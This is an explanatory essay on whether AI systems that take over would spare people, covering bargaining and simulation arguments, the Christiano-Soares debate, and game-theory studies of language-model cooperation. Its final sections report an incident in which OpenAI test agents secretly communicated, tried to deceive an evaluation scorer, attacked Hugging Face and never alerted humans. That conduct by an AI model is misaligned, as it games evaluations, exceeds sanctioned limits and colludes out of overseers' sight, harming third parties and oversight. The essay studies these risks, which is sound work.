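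But the stronger agent would have to base its decision on how the AI system had treated people. By the time it arrived, it would gain nothing by rewarding past kindness unless it feared that something even stronger would judge it. An agent that knew it was the strongest would have no such fear, so the agent just below it could expect no reward. The same reasoning would then apply to each weaker agent, as it does to each earlier round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Uncertainty about who is strongest could prevent this, but it wouldn't determine which rule a stronger agent would apply. A system that preserved older AI models and destroyed people could appeal to the rule "spare other AI systems".

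In another version of the argument, an AI system might suspect that a stronger agent is already watching it in a computer simulation and will reward it for sparing people. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on an online forum in 2007, and defends it against objections from Nate Soares. People who had managed to build a safe AI might run such simulations to help people elsewhere who had failed. If a system put the chance of being in one at one in a thousand, and the reward was worth a millionth of the Sun's output, the expected reward would be 10⁻⁹ of that output, again more than the system would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

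Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might equally reward a system for achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. He also thinks a very capable system could tell the real world from a simulation, partly because the real world would contain far more computing power.

Soares's main reply concerns *decision theory*, the study of how a rational agent should choose. According to some decision theories, an agent should cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with another agent that reasons in the same way, because their choices will match. Soares argues that AI systems following such theories would cooperate only when it served their goals, in response to people who infer that these systems would be generous to humans. Such an agent would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the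 rock will do the same thing whatever the agent chooses.

He thinks people who release an AI system without understanding its mind are in the position of the rock. Suppose it promises them a share s of the universe if they let it out. They release an honest system with probability h and a lying one with probability t. If each wants as much of the universe as possible, honesty is better for the system only if

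h(1 − s) > t.

If s is one half, people must be more than twice as likely to release the honest system. If they can't tell the two apart, h equals t and lying is better for the system. If people asked only for Earth's sunlight, the formula suggests that even a slight ability to detect a liar would be enough. But Soares points out that once the system has been released, it can examine how people made their decision before it chooses whether to keep its promise. If they never looked at the part of its mind that makes this choice, their decision did not depend on its honesty, and it gains nothing by keeping its promise.

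Soares thinks a superintelligence could be sure enough of this to refuse people even one star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. That is roughly the chance of eighty coin tosses all landing heads. He presents the claim that it could be this confident as a guess, and the argument for small gifts depends on whether he is right. He also argues that anyone who understood an AI system well enough to verify such a promise could probably build one that cared about people, and wouldn't need the bargain.

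He allows that someone who cared about people might rescue them. For example, an AI system could store scans of human brains and sell them to friendly aliens. But the rescue would depend on the aliens being compassionate and having something the system wanted.

### What a caring minority could buy

Byrnes allows that game-theoretic equilibria might help humans if at least some AI systems care about people intrinsically. Those systems might need very little power to make that difference.

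Suppose AI systems have divided the Sun's output among themselves. Systems indifferent to people hold 99% of the bargaining power and energy, and systems that care about people hold 1%. The indifferent systems plan to surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would leave Earth dark. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asking them to leave a gap for Earth with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

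The caring systems do have a reason. They could buy the gap by giving the others an equal amount of energy from their own share, which would cost them

4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 0.01 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁸

of their income. For a person who earns $50,000 a year, that would be about a fifth of a cent. The indifferent systems would lose nothing apart from the trouble of building around the gap, so even slight concern among 1% of AI systems might save everyone.

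The 1% could have more or less influence than their share suggests, depending on how AI systems made decisions. If decisions needed a majority and two rival groups each had 49.5% of the votes, either would be willing to spare Earth to win the remaining 1%. If a single group had 99% of the votes and could confiscate energy, the minority might have nothing to trade.

Sunlight may also be a small part of what AI systems would give up by sparing Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that living things are fuel too, and recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he hasn't checked the figure for years. If so, burning the whole biosphere would yield only about ten days of Earth's sunlight, so AI systems would lose little in the long run by saving it. They would give up more in rock and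 metal. Earth contains about half the mass of the four inner planets, so if AI systems were short of building material and couldn't easily get it elsewhere, the minority would not have enough to compensate them.

Providing for people would also take a far larger share of resources at the beginning. While AI systems are confined to Earth, land and energy for people might take up 10% of everything they could use, ten times the minority's entire share. The minority could offer to compensate the others later, since 1% of the Sun's output is 22 million times the energy Earth receives. But rivals would have to trust that promise, and those racing to reach the Sun's energy first might not be willing to wait.

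The minority of AI systems that care about people could lose its power before then. Yudkowsky argues that a developer whose AI system ran off to live on one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. Developers might also replace a system that passed up profits to protect people. A system that cared about people might even change its own goals to win allies that considered this concern a waste.

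The indifferent systems could also exploit the minority's concern. Suppose the caring systems would give up half their income, or 0.5% of the Sun's output, to save Earth. The indifferent systems could then ask for much more than Earth's sunlight is worth to them. If the two sides split the gains equally, the caring systems would hand over about 0.25% of the Sun's output, more than five million times what the indifferent systems would give up by sparing Earth. This would give even systems that had never wanted Earth's sunlight a reason to threaten to take it.

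The minority could discourage this with a policy of often refusing unfair demands. Suppose a fair profit for the seller is 1 unit and the seller demands 10. If the minority agrees slightly less than one time in ten, the seller would make less than 1 on average and would do better to ask for the fair profit. But if the seller made the demand anyway, the minority would refuse about nine times in ten, leaving Earth dark, and the people it wanted to protect would suffer most.

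Even very capable agents might fail to reach a deal. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a strategy can be the best choice given what an agent knows beforehand even if it sometimes ends in a conflict that both sides regret. For example, suppose the seller thinks the minority has an even chance of accepting a demand for 10 and is certain to accept a demand for 1. The seller asks for 10 because that gives it 5 on average. Half the time the minority refuses and Earth goes dark, although both sides would have preferred a deal at 1.

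Finally, the minority might value something that only resembles human welfare. It might want contented creatures that look and talk like people, and use Earth's sunlight to raise those instead. The bargain would otherwise succeed, but the people alive today would not benefit. This possibility became central to a debate over whether AI systems would have any kindness towards people.

### Whether AI systems would be slightly kind

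In 2023 Paul Christiano challenged Soares's and Yudkowsky's confidence that AI systems that took over would care too little about humans to let them live. He asked only whether such systems would devote a tiny part of their resources to what existing weak creatures want. He argued that people devote well over a millionth of their resources to what animals want. Since humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know, he found it strange to be 90% sure that AI systems would devote less than a trillionth.

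A very small fraction of the Sun's output could be enough for humans to survive. By Yudkowsky's figures, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies need about 800 gigawatts. A trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 500 times that, but only about 0.2% of the sunlight Earth receives. A billionth is about twice the sunlight Earth receives. Christiano therefore thought that people might go on living with a billionth, but might survive only as stored minds with a trillionth.

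Like Soares, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to many accidents of evolution and culture. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes kindness less surprising in other minds, because those minds may have different causes of their own. The disagreement depends partly on whether the causes are alternatives or are all necessary. If each of ten independent causes has a 5% chance of producing slight kindness on its own, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten are necessary and each has a 50% chance of being present, the chance of kindness is about 0.1%. Neither side had a way to measure these probabilities.

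Christiano added that AI training has sources of kindness that evolution lacked. AI systems learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers train them to treat people well. He also thought competition would hardly select against spending a tiny share of income on people. A system that grew by 10% a year but spent a billionth of its income on people would, after a thousand years, be only about one part in ten million poorer than a rival that spent nothing on them. This is a good reply to the claim that competition must eliminate all concern for people, but it applies only when protecting them takes such a small share of income. In a race on Earth, the waste heat from rapid industrial growth could make the planet uninhabitable, and a system that cared very slightly about people might not slow down to prevent it.

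An agent can also care slightly about others and still have much stronger reasons to harm them. People spend money to protect animals, but they also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. An AI system wouldn't need people for food, but it might value their land more than their happiness.

Soares accepted that a trillionth of an AI system's resources might be enough if the system cared about people in the right way, but he thought it unlikely that a system would care in that way. It might grant everyone's wishes, including those of people who would ruin themselves, or satisfy a baby's present desires and never let the baby grow up. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if people met a young alien species, they would try to teach it friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. People may not use even a millionth of their resources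 to give a creature what it wants if something slightly different appeals to them more.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want. He argued that most people would try something else if the aliens hated their help, and wouldn't need a complete theory of the aliens' welfare to see that they shouldn't kill them. Soares still worried that creatures could agree to each small change and end up as something they would never have chosen to become. But he moved slightly towards Christiano's view, and now gave at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI system would preserve existing humans and change them to suit itself.

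Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, raised a different objection. He suggested that an AI system might begin with some concern for existing people and lose it on reflection, as many people stopped caring what the gods wanted once they no longer believed in them. The system might come to see "what existing people want" as an equally confused idea, or decide that other possible beings deserved its help more. Christiano doubted that humans who reflected for a long time would abandon nearly all their concern for existing creatures. He thought people who became utilitarians might, but most people wouldn't.

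Yudkowsky uses his comparison with Arnault only to show that wealth alone gives nobody a reason to give, so it doesn't settle the matter. Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, and Christiano claims that AI systems might want people to live. Yudkowsky answers that if developers could make an AI system care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since keeping everyone alive takes so little energy. Christiano thought a takeover would be dangerous even if AI systems were slightly kind. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, because war and rapid industrialisation could kill people the winners would have preferred to keep alive.

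## How today's AI systems cooperate, with each other and with people

Christiano expected AI systems to acquire some kindness from imitating people and from being trained to treat people well. Today's language models often cooperate, but kindness is only one possible reason. A model may be imitating human text, in which people cooperate and game theorists explain why they should. Its developer may have trained it to be agreeable or to work with other AI systems. Or it may cooperate only when doing so earns it the highest score.

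To find out which explanation is right, researchers can change the situation and see whether the model goes on cooperating:

| Change | If it imitates people | If its developer trained it to cooperate | If it responds to incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players know which round is the last | Cooperates until near the end, as people often do | Cooperates to the end | Defects in the last round, and perhaps earlier |
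| New payoffs make cooperation pointless | Goes on cooperating if the game still looks familiar | Goes on cooperating | Stops |
| The partner can't retaliate | Shares something, as many people do | Treats the partner as before | Exploits the partner |
| Nobody is watching | Cooperates somewhat less | Depends on whether it learned to cooperate or to be seen cooperating | Stops, if only observers would have penalised it |

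These predictions are rough because the explanations overlap. For example, a model can learn from human text how to respond to incentives, and developers can also reward it for responding that way. Testing the same model before and after its developer's later training would show most directly what that training contributed.

### Two players and many rounds

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games with a limited number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player defected even once, GPT-4 defected in every round after that. This strategy is called grim trigger, and GPT-4 had probably learned about it from text. But a model that responded to incentives might also do this if it expected the threat of defection to keep its partner cooperating.

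GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, a game where two players want to do the same thing but disagree about which thing. Suppose that Ann gets 2 points and Bob gets 1 if both go to a concert, the reverse if both go to a football match, and neither gets anything if they split up. If they took turns, they would average 1.5 points each. When GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 failed to follow the pattern. It may just have been bad at the game, since neither incentives nor imitation explains this well. Following the pattern would have earned it points in every round, and people take turns all the time.

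Some later models coordinated better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination in repeated rounds of this game, GPT-4o was moderately successful, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *FAIRGAME* also varied the language of the game. The payoffs are the same in every language, so a model that responded only to incentives would play the same way in all of them.

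Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, changed the incentives. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten traditional strategies such as tit-for-tat. In each round, a player scored 5 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 3 for mutual cooperation (R), 1 for mutual defection (P) and 0 for cooperating with a defector (S). They prompted the models to maximise their total score and told them how likely the match was to end after each round.

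By the formula for grim trigger, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. A 10% chance of ending means δ = 0.9, and a 25% chance means δ = 0.75, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in both cases. With a 75% chance of ending, δ is only 0.25, and a player does better by defecting. The two newer models cooperated in these shares of their moves:

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) |
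|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Unlike GPT-4o mini, Gemini behaved much as the incentives explanation predicts. GPT-4o mini's higher cooperation rate in the last row may reflect shorter matches rather than a greater willingness to cooperate. The matches in that row lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so three-quarters of moves were opening moves. Any player that opens by cooperating and retaliates later will have a higher cooperation rate in short matches, because it has fewer chances to retaliate.

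Both models presumably learned from similar human text, so imitation alone doesn't easily explain the difference between them. The difference might come from their developers' later training or from the models' different designs, and comparing finished models can't separate these causes.

The models also explained nearly 32,000 of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning, which often concerned the opponent's strategy and how long the match might last, influenced what the models did. The reasoning was sometimes poor. In a match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini noted that its opponent had defected twice, then chose to defect because the game might end soon. The opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that never defects first, so it must have been responding to Gemini's own defections. Always cooperating with this opponent earns about 12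 points per match on average, while always defecting earns about 9.2. Gemini seems to have tried to respond to incentives but misjudged them.

These results don't show whether either model cares about anyone. Gemini defected after being prompted to maximise its score, in a game where the points were of no use to anybody. GPT-4o mini cooperated with opponents that were mostly short computer programs, which can't be better or worse off. A model could play ruthlessly or generously in these games regardless of how much it cared about people.

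### Selection among models

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes also applied selection to language model agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). The agents played a game in which they could give resources to one another, and the recipient got twice the amount given. The more successful half of each generation survived, and newcomers could learn from the survivors' strategies. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while those based on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. All three groups faced the same incentives, so the difference must have come from the models or from chance.

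Payne and Alloui-Cros had models compete alongside traditional strategies, and gave successful players more copies in the next phase. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, ruthlessness earned more. Gemini, the ruthless model, grew from 2 copies to 16 over five phases, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third. When the chance was 10%, ruthlessness didn't earn more, and Gemini stayed at 2 copies while GPT-4o mini grew from 2 to 3.

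With a 25% chance, the number of copies of each strategy never changed, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as remarkable stability. But they rounded to whole copies, so a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third. They also ran each tournament only once.

The two studies suggest that how much a company's models cooperate can vary. OpenAI's model was the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's game, but its models cooperated more than Google's in all seven later tournaments.

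### Conventions among models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents play a version of the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had used with people. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on one name.

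Each agent earned more by matching its partner, which explains why they agreed but not which name they chose. Some populations consistently favoured one name even though individual agents had shown no preference for it. Imitation or training may have given the models slight tendencies that grew as they responded to one another. If so, testing AI systems one at a time may not reveal which norms they would develop together. Researchers could check that the models were responding to the reward, and not just copying one another, by rewarding partners for choosing different names.

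A committed minority could also make a population switch to another name, as in the human experiments, although the size of the minority needed varied greatly between models. This is slightly encouraging for people who hope that a few AI systems that care about humans could influence the rest. But no agent in this game loses anything by adopting the minority's name once others use it, whereas AI systems that adopted a norm of protecting people might have to give up land or energy.

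### Cooperation between AI systems and people

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped people in a network to coordinate. It also cites evidence that players who always cooperate can sustain cooperation among more self-interested people. A simple program can behave in either of these ways, so an AI system could make a human group more cooperative without caring about its members.

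In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose products, academic papers and films from pairs of descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose what a model had described. This could put people at a disadvantage if AI systems made hiring or purchasing decisions. But the result shows a preference for a style of writing, which doesn't mean that models want other AI systems to do well.

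Payne and Alloui-Cros ran one tournament with more AI players, in which models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic played one another, a program that estimated its opponent's strategy, and a program that moved at random. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros think that even Gemini recognised that it would profit from cooperating with such capable opponents. The opponents were also less likely to defect first than many of those in the other tournaments, so the models had less reason to retaliate. The prompt, as they describe it, didn't tell a model who its opponent was.

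A better test of favouritism would show a model the same sequence of moves twice, attributing it once to a person and once to another AI system. If the model treated the two differently, the payoffs couldn't be the reason. Researchers could then run the same test on the model as it was before its developer's later training, to see whether the difference came from human text.

### The Hugging Face incident

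In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a much larger scale, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. It was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain hidden data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

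Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned to them looked for ways to pass anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

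The investigators had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
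| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning help | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. But if the classifications are roughly right, incentives explain most of the cooperation. The agents had the same problem and could solve it faster by sharing what they learned.

Some of their behaviour is harder to explain this way. Agents shared discoveries that could no longer help them, and some ran experiments that risked ruining their own task so that others could learn from the result. In a public-goods game, a selfish player would leave such contributions to others. METR found only a few explicit trades and noticed no free-riding. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls this behaviour "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

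But many of the volunteers had little to lose. Coordinators often recruited agents that had nearly used up their computing budget or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run early after others pressed it, reasoning that its own chances might already be near zero. Another, which had proposed this kind of experiment, cancelled its own attempt shortly before submitting its task because it estimated that the attempt had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of making it fail. An agent with nothing to lose will help others even if its w, from the land-clearing example in the first section, is only slightly above zero, so its help is weak evidence of strong concern.

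The agents also developed norms. They posted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work. When an agent responsible for a shared file stopped replying, another looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and replaced the file only after nobody objected. Other agents were less careful, and one gave the rest only about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began signing their messages to prove who had sent them.

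Imitation may explain the form of these norms, since human writing is full of teams, deadlines and vetoes. The agents' willingness to help may come more from training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model. Training copies on a combined score would push them towards cooperation, as the earlier self-play example showed, but the investigation did not cover how OpenAI had trained this model.

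Researchers could separate the explanations by repeating the situation with small changes. If the agents helped because of incentives, they should help less when another agent's success would lower their own score. If they helped because of training, a version of the model that wasn't trained to collaborate should help less. Replacing the other agents with people who asked for the same help would show whether the agents helped only AI systems. The investigators could not run such tests on the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

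The agents' norms gave people very little protection. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and a few refused or limited what they did. One decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which an agent alerted them. In one exception to this pattern, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the other agents, and one vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system.

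These figures don't describe AI agents in general, because most agents in the tests never appeared on the message board, and those that did usually had an impossible task. Other AI models did much of the analysis, and the investigators warn that these models sometimes made mistakes or described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

### How much this tells us about more capable systems

Payne and Alloui-Cros also tested an older model from each company. When the match had a 10% chance of ending, Google's older model cooperated in 63% of its moves and the newer one in 85%. With a 25% chance, the figures were 47% and 77%. OpenAI's models changed less, from about 80% to 87% in both cases. More capable models may therefore cooperate more where cooperation earns more. But the newer Google model almost never cooperated when the match was likely to end at once, so its higher rates elsewhere don't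 necessarily mean it was kinder. Two models from each company are too few to establish a trend, and all four are much weaker than the best systems of 2026.

No player in these tournaments had power over another, and either player could retaliate if the match continued. We can therefore learn little from them about how an AI system would behave if people could no longer punish it. In a more relevant test, a model would control something a person needed, the person would be unable to retaliate, and sharing would leave the model worse off.

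A very capable system would be harder to convince that nobody was watching, so one that cooperated only to avoid getting caught could pass thousands of tests, just as one that cared about people could. Han and colleagues point out that even when machines behave as people do, different processes may produce the behaviour. Researchers would not depend on such tests if they could read a system's motives from its internal calculations.

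Cotra thinks the Hugging Face incident is a warning about much more capable systems. Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, it felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. A commenter on her essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found it useful to communicate and to influence the scorer. If so, their cooperation might have ended with the tasks. But agents that cooperate only to complete a task could still do serious harm if the task required it.

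The incident also bears on Millidge's hope that AI systems friendly to people could band together against those that aren't. The agents could organise themselves within hours, and some recognised that the others were acting wrongly, but none called for human help. However, nearly all were copies of one model. Systems from rival developers might be more willing to report one another, but they might also benefit from cooperating at people's expense. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) considers one such possibility, in which AI agents in an energy market collude without any explicit agreement.
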